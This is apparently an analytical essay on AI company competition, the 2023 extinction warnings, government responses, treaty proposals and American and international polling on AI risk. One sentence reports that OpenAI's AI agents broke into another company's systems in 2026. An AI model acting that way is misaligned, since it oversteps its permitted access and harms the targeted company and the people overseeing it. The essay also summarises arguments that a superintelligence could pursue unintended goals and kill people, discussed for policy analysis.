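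Companies founded by people who feared AI may not stay careful. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 in 2019, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that "a misplaced worry". When a feared harm doesn't appear, people may reasonably relax, but they can also relax too much. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that the company dissolved over roughly two years. A founder's early caution is weak evidence of how a company will behave once it has thousands of staff and has taken investors' money.

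OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that careful people should be at the front of AI development. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic has argued similarly that researchers need the most capable models to study the problems that appear only in them.

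However, frontier safety research can also speed up AI development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly in the hope of making it safer. The method later turned a language model that only continued text into an assistant that millions of people wanted to use.

The companies have also been inconsistent in supporting regulation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which gave it weight. But in 2024 OpenAI joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047, a California safety bill, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2026, OpenAI asked California for stronger rules after its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Even so, worried founders probably made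 regulation somewhat more likely, if only because a government finds it hard to dismiss a warning from the company it would regulate.

**Staying at the front requires competing.** The founders' critics accept this claim most readily, and it is why they object to the whole plan. The competition began before OpenAI had a product. Altman wrote to Musk at the time that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had recruited.

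Two years earlier, Bostrom had helped work out the danger of extra competitors in a model he published with Armstrong and Shulman. In the earlier example with µ = 2 and maximum enmity, two teams that didn't know their own or each other's skill took no risk. Adding a third team raises the chance of disaster to 33%, unless its arrival also cuts enmity by at least a third. There is little sign that the arrival of OpenAI or Anthropic reduced enmity. At a summit in India in February 2026, the prime minister encouraged the executives on stage to join hands, and Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, refused.

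All the teams in that model are equally willing to take risks. A more careful newcomer would take less risk but would also be less likely to win.

Defenders reply that a strong leader can discourage others from entering. In an October 2022 email quoted by Willison, Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a small model for anyone to run would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". But after ChatGPT came out, investors rushed to fund new efforts. Defenders also argue that rivals copy a careful company's good practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within eight months. The British government was also asking companies for such policies that autumn, so Anthropic can claim only part of the credit.

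Nobody knows how much danger an extra competitor adds, or whether its care and influence make up for it. A prospective founder is badly placed to judge, because the optimism that leads people to start companies also tends to make them overrate their own care.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI tried to limit the harm it might do as a competitor. In its Charter, first published in April 2018 according to Willison (2026), it said it was worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

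OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help the leader makes sense in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a close rival can push the leader into taking risks. If a close second drops out, the leader has time to be careful, and the second developer's help would widen the lead over everyone else. OpenAI also gave up little by making the promise, because it applied only if OpenAI was losing.

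OpenAI's Charter promised that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and would start helping it. The promise's weakness was that OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met those conditions. OpenAI came closest to merging with a safety-minded rival in November 2023, when its directors, having just fired Altman, briefly spoke to Amodei about combining OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership. They were trying to resolve a crisis, not carry out the Charter. Reuters reported that news of the idea infuriated many employees, which suggests the promise would be hard to keep.

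OpenAI's restructuring plan of December 2024 did not mention the promise, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out. The attorneys general of California and Delaware brought it back in October 2025 as one of their conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter as a description of its principles, and Delaware News (2025) reports a commitment to use those principles in carrying out the mission. However, the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

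In April 2026 Altman published five new principles that leave out the Charter's promise to step aside. They say only that OpenAI expects periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. As a reading of the company's formal position, that conclusion goes a little too far, since the Charter was still on its website in August with the clause intact. But a policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June names the new principles as its guide. In September Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed to the clause and to describe what it had done to prepare. A rival deciding how much risk to take would be unwise to count on the promise.

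### Would large models have come anyway?

There is direct evidence only for the timing of ChatGPT. OpenAI once considered releasing it in March 2023, about four months after the actual release.

Google is the first reason to think the founders made little difference to the development of large language models in general. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all such models, and the company had experimental chatbots before ChatGPT. It also had more money and chips than OpenAI, so someone there would surely have tried bigger models eventually.

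OpenAI was the first to bet so heavily on the size of language models. It released GPT-3 in 2020, and the same year some of the people who later founded Anthropic published measurements showing that language models improve predictably as they grow. Even with GPT-3 as an example to follow, DeepMind did not announce a comparable model until December 2021. A reasonable guess is that these founders brought large models forward by one or two years, though nobody can check this. They probably had a greater effect on investment and the pace of product releases. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards more powerful models. In June 2026 both companies hoped to use the money from stock market listings to outpace each other, according to DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI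 in IPO race* (2026).

Some people who fear AI still think the exchange was worth making because they would trust a bank or an unworried technology company less, and they may be right about those alternatives. Even so, those who were persuaded made a sacrifice to push ahead with AI rather than hold back.

The public played almost no part in the founding of these companies. The people who mattered were a few researchers and donors who could build AI or pay for it, and in 2015 they had no moratorium to support and no law to campaign for. Shoppers worried about a product could refuse to buy it, but a worried billionaire who believed that AI was inevitable could do little except fund a laboratory.

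### Are the warnings advertising?

Critics on the left and right have accused AI executives of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to delay regulation of the harms AI already causes. If so, the companies with the most to sell should be doing it most. In late 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter found that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company to have explicitly said that AI could end humanity. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, said AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped".

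Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen did not act as though fear of AI was good for business. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook (now Meta) would harm the world. Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that Andreessen was furious at the "doomer" movement in November 2023.

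The charge fits OpenAI better than it fits the industry. Altman gave his starkest warnings when he was looking for support, and he softened them as the company grew. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only downside he specified was disruption to jobs. A commenter on The Obsolete Newsletter's article thinks this is how someone would act if they had used fear to raise money and no longer needed it. The article speculates that Altman meant what he said in 2015 and later came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. Amodei's public emphasis also became more optimistic in 2024, but few people doubt that he is worried.

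Even a sincere warning can attract money, because investors who hear it may conclude that AI will be very valuable. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than its leader's statements, which is why it mattered that in September 2026 Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

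## The expert warnings of 2023 and what governments did

In 2023 leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies publicly warned that AI might cause human extinction. Within eight months the United States had issued an executive order on AI, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm, and Britain and the United States had announced institutes to test advanced models. By mid-2025 a new American president had revoked the order, and both countries had removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

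### What AI researchers believed

Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They ask respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The results below come from four sources: Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017); AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022); AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023); and Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

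| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average chance | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share giving at least 50% | 3% | 9% | – |

Two further questions in 2022, and three in 2023, were directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording. Grace ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

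ChatGPT and the best-known warnings both appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet researchers did not become more worried. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell, and average answers to the direct questions barely changed (from 15.7% to 16.2% on one, and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the other). So nearly half of these researchers already saw a substantial risk in the summer of 2022, when few of them were saying so in public.

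Researchers who worried about AI may have thought they were unusual. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys, people often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried. In 2022, 59% of respondents attributed other people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, according to the journal version of the 2023 paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. A researcher who feared a catastrophe therefore had some reason to expect colleagues to think less of anyone who admitted it. This resembles the hidden preferences in Kuran's model, but it is only a guess that researchers kept quiet for this reason.

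Critics of the surveys think the questions invite alarming answers. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in 2023 because of the framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

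AI Impacts replies that its invitations did not mention risk, and that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it unlikely that worried researchers skewed the median by replying more often, but it also means that many answers were guesses. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

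*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey from University College London (UCL), asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It went to 99,516 researchers in the summer of 2024 and got 4,260 usable replies, a rate of about 4%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. These results are compatible with those of Grace's surveys, which measured belief, because the UCL question came closer to measuring salience. A person can think extinction 10% likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

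Researchers also disagreed about whether to slow AI development. In 2023, 35% said slower global progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

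### A letter, a resignation and a sentence

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, and Musk, who had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared.

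Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google at the start of May, aged 75, so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI would take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people, but no longer thought so. He gave up his job, though this was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a researcher in mid-career. His warning was unusually credible because he had little to gain by frightening people about his own life's work.

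On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for the world to make reducing the danger of extinction from AI "a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had not signed the March letter, also signed. The statement was much easier for them to support because it contained no specific demands.

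Still, the statement was a public signal that could help in an assurance game. The three executives and every government could now see that all three had publicly expressed the same fear. If the executives had been holding back from a pause only because they doubted that their rivals were worried, one of them might have offered to pause if the others did. None made such an offer, and none of the companies that signed paused. By the end of the six months proposed in the March letter, Anthropic had released a new version of Claude and Google DeepMind was preparing its Gemini models. More than three years passed before Amodei called for slowing AI development and Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts.

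Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, immediately questioned the signatories' sincerity. They argued that company heads who thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. They suspected that most signatories thought the danger was further away. An executive could fairly reply that shutting down alone would leave AI development to rivals. That is a reason to offer to shut down if rivals do too, but it doesn't explain why nobody made such an offer.

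### How the warnings reached officials

In March 2023 the British government promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation. In April it set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, which it presented partly as a way to help British industry build and adopt them. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. Two weeks later he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He then chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently written an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race to "God-like AI".

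Officials knew of the idea that AI could cause extinction before the May statement. Lazar and colleagues noted on the day it appeared that Downing Street and a White House strategy document had already mentioned the risk. But Sunak had just met three of the people who would sign the statement, so they may have influenced him in private.

Sunak's account is the best evidence that the warnings mattered. In a speech on 26 October he read out the May statement and said that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He cited this danger, along with terrorism and cyberattacks, as reasons for setting up an AI Safety Institute in Britain. He also said that people need not lose sleep over losing control of AI and that Britain would not rush to regulate. He had other motives for the summit, which gave Britain a prominent part in a new field after it left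 the European Union.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States and China both signed its declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits on anyone. Several companies separately agreed to let governments test new models before release, but they could withdraw.

The American order of 30 October had some legal force. President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, more than any company was known to have used at the time. Much of the rest of the order concerned fraud, discrimination, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI.

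Biden seems to have worried about different things from Sunak. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is an AI, after which, Reed said, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Like Reagan before he watched *The Day After*, Biden was already concerned before he saw the film. In a speech in London on 1 November, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute and argued that existential threats should include present harms, such as an old person losing their health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

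### Was it the warnings or ChatGPT?

The release of ChatGPT could also explain why governments acted in 2023. It reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, and politicians could try it for themselves. In January 2015, years before ChatGPT, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers signed an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, but it did not lead to a summit.

Press coverage of the 2022 survey followed the same pattern. AI Impacts published the results in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. The survey's web page lists nine notable citations in newspapers and magazines, including the *New York Times*, the *Economist* and *Vox*, and all nine date from 2023. The researchers' opinions hadn't changed in the meantime, but ChatGPT had given journalists a reason to ask about them.

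ChatGPT probably put AI on every government's agenda, but a popular chatbot does not by itself lead a government to test for loss of control. China's rules on generative AI, in force from August 2023, dealt largely with what chatbots might say to the public. The European Union, which had been working on an AI law since 2021, added duties for general-purpose models. The warnings shaped Britain's response, which was more unusual. It built an institute around the most extreme risks and hired people who had been warning about them.

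The warnings made less difference in the United States. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so the Biden administration would probably have issued some kind of executive order on AI even without the warnings. But that order might not have included a reporting rule for very large models, or come with an institute to test them.

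### What governments gave up

Few of these measures cost governments much. Signing the Bletchley declaration cost nothing, and hosting the summit brought Sunak good publicity. Britain spent more on its institute, starting with £100 million for the taskforce. But in March 2023 the government had announced about £900 million for computing power, including a new supercomputer, in the hope of keeping up with other countries. Congress provided about $10 million for the American institute in its first full year, less than a thousandth of what it had set aside in 2022 to subsidise chipmaking.

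No government in 2023 accepted slower AI development in order to reduce the risk. Biden's reporting rule for AI companies came closest to a sacrifice, since it gave the companies extra work and exposed him to complaints from Republicans that he was misusing an emergency law. But a company that filed its reports could go on training as fast as before.

The institutes might still have made restraint easier later. Governments that want to check each other's compliance with an agreement need people who understand advanced models, and until 2023 few of those people worked for governments. By this reasoning, the institutes were a cheap way to make governments more able to act, although they did not change what a country would gain or lose by acting.

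### New governments and new names

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, which made American dominance in AI the goal. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, so the policy changed because a new government took office, not because officials had changed their minds. Musk, who had warned about AI for a decade, was one of Trump's closest advisers that month, but his presence did not prevent the repeal.

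The official title changed from "AI Safety" to "AI Action" for the next major summit after Bletchley and Seoul, held in Paris in February 2025. Vice-President JD Vance told the audience that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Britain said the text lacked clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

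Four days after the Paris summit opened, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The work changed less than the names. Britain's institute dropped bias and free speech but kept studying weapons and cyberattacks, and in July it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI under human control. The American centre continued to test models, with more emphasis on national security and Chinese competitors.

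Changes of government cannot fully explain the shift in policy. Emmanuel Macron was president when France signed the Bletchley declaration, and he later used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. In Britain, Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to create those rules by the time it renamed the AI Safety Institute.

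There is little sign that these leaders had found reasons to think AI safer. An international panel led by Bengio, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, published a long report on the dangers less than two weeks before the Paris meeting. But moving quickly had become more valuable. Britain's economy was weak, and in January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning. The officials could hold the same beliefs as in 2023 and still act differently, because acting on those beliefs in 2023 had required so little of them.

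### A treaty through wide belief

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it, by adjusting billions of numbers whose workings they don't understand. A superintelligence made this way, they say, would almost certainly have goals that nobody intended, and would kill people in pursuing them. They want an international treaty that limits the chips and research needed to build one, with military force against illegal data centres as a last resort.

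Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people in the 1950s thought nuclear war was inevitable, and that leaders avoided it partly because they understood that they would lose it too. They do not expect leaders to become more altruistic, but if leaders believed that any superintelligence would kill them and their families, whoever built it, they would have nothing to gain from winning the race. Wide public belief would make it safer for politicians to say this openly and would help each government see that others had reached the same view.

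The logic holds in the model of Roussel and colleagues. In the earlier example of two equal countries, with the speed gained by racing held fixed, each country would pause whatever its rival did if the risk of catastrophe were above about 64%, even if it thought catastrophe no worse than losing. At the median researcher's estimate of 5%, C, the harm from a catastrophe, would have to be above 32. The book's plan therefore works only if leaders become far more pessimistic than most AI researchers or think catastrophe enormously worse than defeat. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam contrasts the UCL survey with the book's title for a similar reason.

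The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with people as different as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, this one called for a measure that would have required them to give up a great deal.

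The main objection to the hope for a treaty is that governments have already heard the warning. Sunak quoted it in a speech and declined to regulate. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to the book, answers that officials have heard the warning without taking it in. Policymakers in Washington often think the companies have their systems under control, while people in the companies expect governments to step in. The supplement quotes the head of Google as saying that the risk is "actually pretty high", but the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally. It also reports an adviser's view that, as of June 2025, most of Congress did not believe the companies were really trying to build superintelligence.

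This is a good explanation of why some politicians did nothing, and it means that the events of 2023 did not fairly test what leaders would do if they were convinced. It explains Sunak's response less well, because he understood the claim, repeated it and judged it unlikely. He had already heard from the most respected people in the field, so persuading someone like him would take new evidence or a much higher estimate of the danger.

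Even governments convinced of the danger would need assurance that others would hold back too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from Soares's institute, acknowledges that those racing to build superintelligence face a collective action problem like the prisoner's dilemma. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Members would track AI chips and inspect how their owners used them, so neither country would have to trust that the other feared AI enough to comply.

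## What polls and experiments show about public concern

Yudkowsky and Soares want the public to believe in the danger from AI, and in one sense most Americans already do. In a poll released on 30 September 2026, 73% said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when another pollster asked American voters around the start of June for their two most important issues, only 6% named AI. Politicians have much more reason to respond to how highly voters rank an issue than to how many people are concerned about it.

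### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans that autumn, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had alarmed the public and the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. While 48% said AI was already "good enough" and favoured a pause to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits.

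CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). In the same poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press-NORC research centre in which 64% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow.

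The share of people who choose a halt depends on the other options in the poll. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, and 30% favored stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% favored slowing down. Politico's pollster asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing, so the 48% who chose a pause probably include many people who would have accepted a slower pace.

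In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that leaders who warned of extinction believed what they said, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who mainly fears misuse may want tighter control over who can use AI but have no strong view on how fast companies develop it.

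### Has concern grown?

Quinnipiac's 73% is 27 points higher than a YouGov result from April 2023, but the questions differed too much for the gap to measure growth in concern. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race", and 46% were "very" (19%) or "somewhat" (27%) concerned. Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten" humanity, is much broader. YouGov used similarly broad wording in August 2023, when it asked registered voters whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said it could. Quinnipiac's result three years later is close to those figures, although Quinnipiac asked about concern rather than belief.

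Questions that pollsters have repeated word for word are a better guide. YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race, and Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) covers a repeated question on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks whether it will reduce the number of jobs. The table shows the percentage who gave the worried answer to each question.

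| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | – | 46, then 43 | 36 | – | – |
| More harm than good, ages 18–29 (Gallup) | – | – | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | – | – | 56 | 70 |

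The 43% comes from a YouGov (2023) survey of 1,989 adults in November 2023. The 36% comes from a survey of 1,110 adults a year later, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. Pew's latest figure is from June 2026, before the September alarm.

General unease rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and the expert warnings appeared, and has barely changed since. Fear of extinction declined gradually over the following year and a half. The recent increases have been in worry about jobs and in concern among young people. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also finds that young adults' concern has kept rising and links it to fear of losing work. Quinnipiac had recorded its 14-point rise in pessimism about jobs by March 2026, so the September warnings cannot have caused it.

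Fear of extinction has since recovered among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Two dates are too few to show how much of the liberals' change followed the September warnings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide in a poll taken on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

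Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the alarm. In late September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which the pollsters describe as little changed since March. This is weak evidence that the alarm had no effect, because a warning about extinction need not change what people expect from AI day to day. It does suggest that the alarm did not make people more negative about AI in general.

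Concern about losing control of AI is unlikely to have fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, a finding some campaigners attribute to Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). The foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe in June 2025, so measuring a two-year fall would require an earlier poll that asked similar people the same question. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at the foundation, cite the report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* as evidence that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60%. YouGov's series fell by only ten points, and Pew's did not move, as it probably would have if concern had halved.

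### From agreeing to caring

People agree most readily with a statement someone else has written. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of American voters in July 2023 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Far fewer think human extinction from AI is likely. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% said it was likely (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

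Even fewer people name AI without a prompt. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear and similar weapons in 42%, pandemics in 37%, asteroids and other cosmic events in 25%, and AI in 9%. In 2023, YouGov had shown people in Britain a list of threats and let them pick up to three, and 17% picked AI or robots.

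Nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave three answers to its open question, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two each. That should have made every figure higher in the open question. It did for climate change (58% against 38%), which makes the drop for AI more informative. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of extinction by AI until somebody mentions it, or that they may think of it but leave it out because it looks silly. If the second explanation is right, some people are hiding their concern in the way Kuran describes, and a respectable public warning could lead them to express it.

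Concern drops most when people have to choose which issues matter most to them. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters surveyed thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not choose it, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who held that belief.

Extinction also ranks low among worries about AI itself. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 84% of Americans worry about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, while 41% worry that some technology will end the human race. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. asked people to rate 16 possible concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the rest.

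AP-NORC asked Americans to rate several goals separately, so respondents could call all of them important without showing which they would put first. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as said so about protecting workers. Most also said growing the economy was highly important, though a government that slowed AI down might have to give up some growth.

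These findings resemble Fiske's on the nuclear freeze, which most Americans supported without doing anything about it.

### Opinion in other countries

People in other countries also want AI regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries on how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. Support was strong in all seven, but highest in China, Britain and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India. People who thought AI was very risky were more likely to want regulation, as were people who knew more about it.

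The Chinese result gives some hope that two rival powers might both hold back, but respondents may mean different things by "regulation". Someone who wants the government to stop chatbots spreading rumours would agree that AI requires regulation. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of many surveys, finds that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain, so Chinese respondents could easily want AI both regulated and built quickly. Their government also already regulates AI, and they may be reluctant to tell a stranger that AI shouldn't be regulated.

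The pattern in continental Europe is close to the American one. In an earlier survey, about 11% of Dutch respondents included AI when asked to name likely causes of extinction, compared with about 7% in a parallel US survey, according to Rethink Priorities. The Seismic Foundation polled about 2,000 people in each of France, Germany, Poland, Britain and the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Across the five countries, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

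### What changes people's minds

The Harvard event of March 2026 shows that hearing an argument at length can raise people's estimates of the risk. The audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after.

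The change was smaller than it looks from the medians, because respondents chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median moved by one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 didn't move. Among the 15 who had heard little about the subject, nine moved up, none moved down, and the average rise was 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

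Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves, and they acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Nobody asked the audience again a month later. After the television film *The Day After* aired, the extra attention to nuclear war faded within several weeks.

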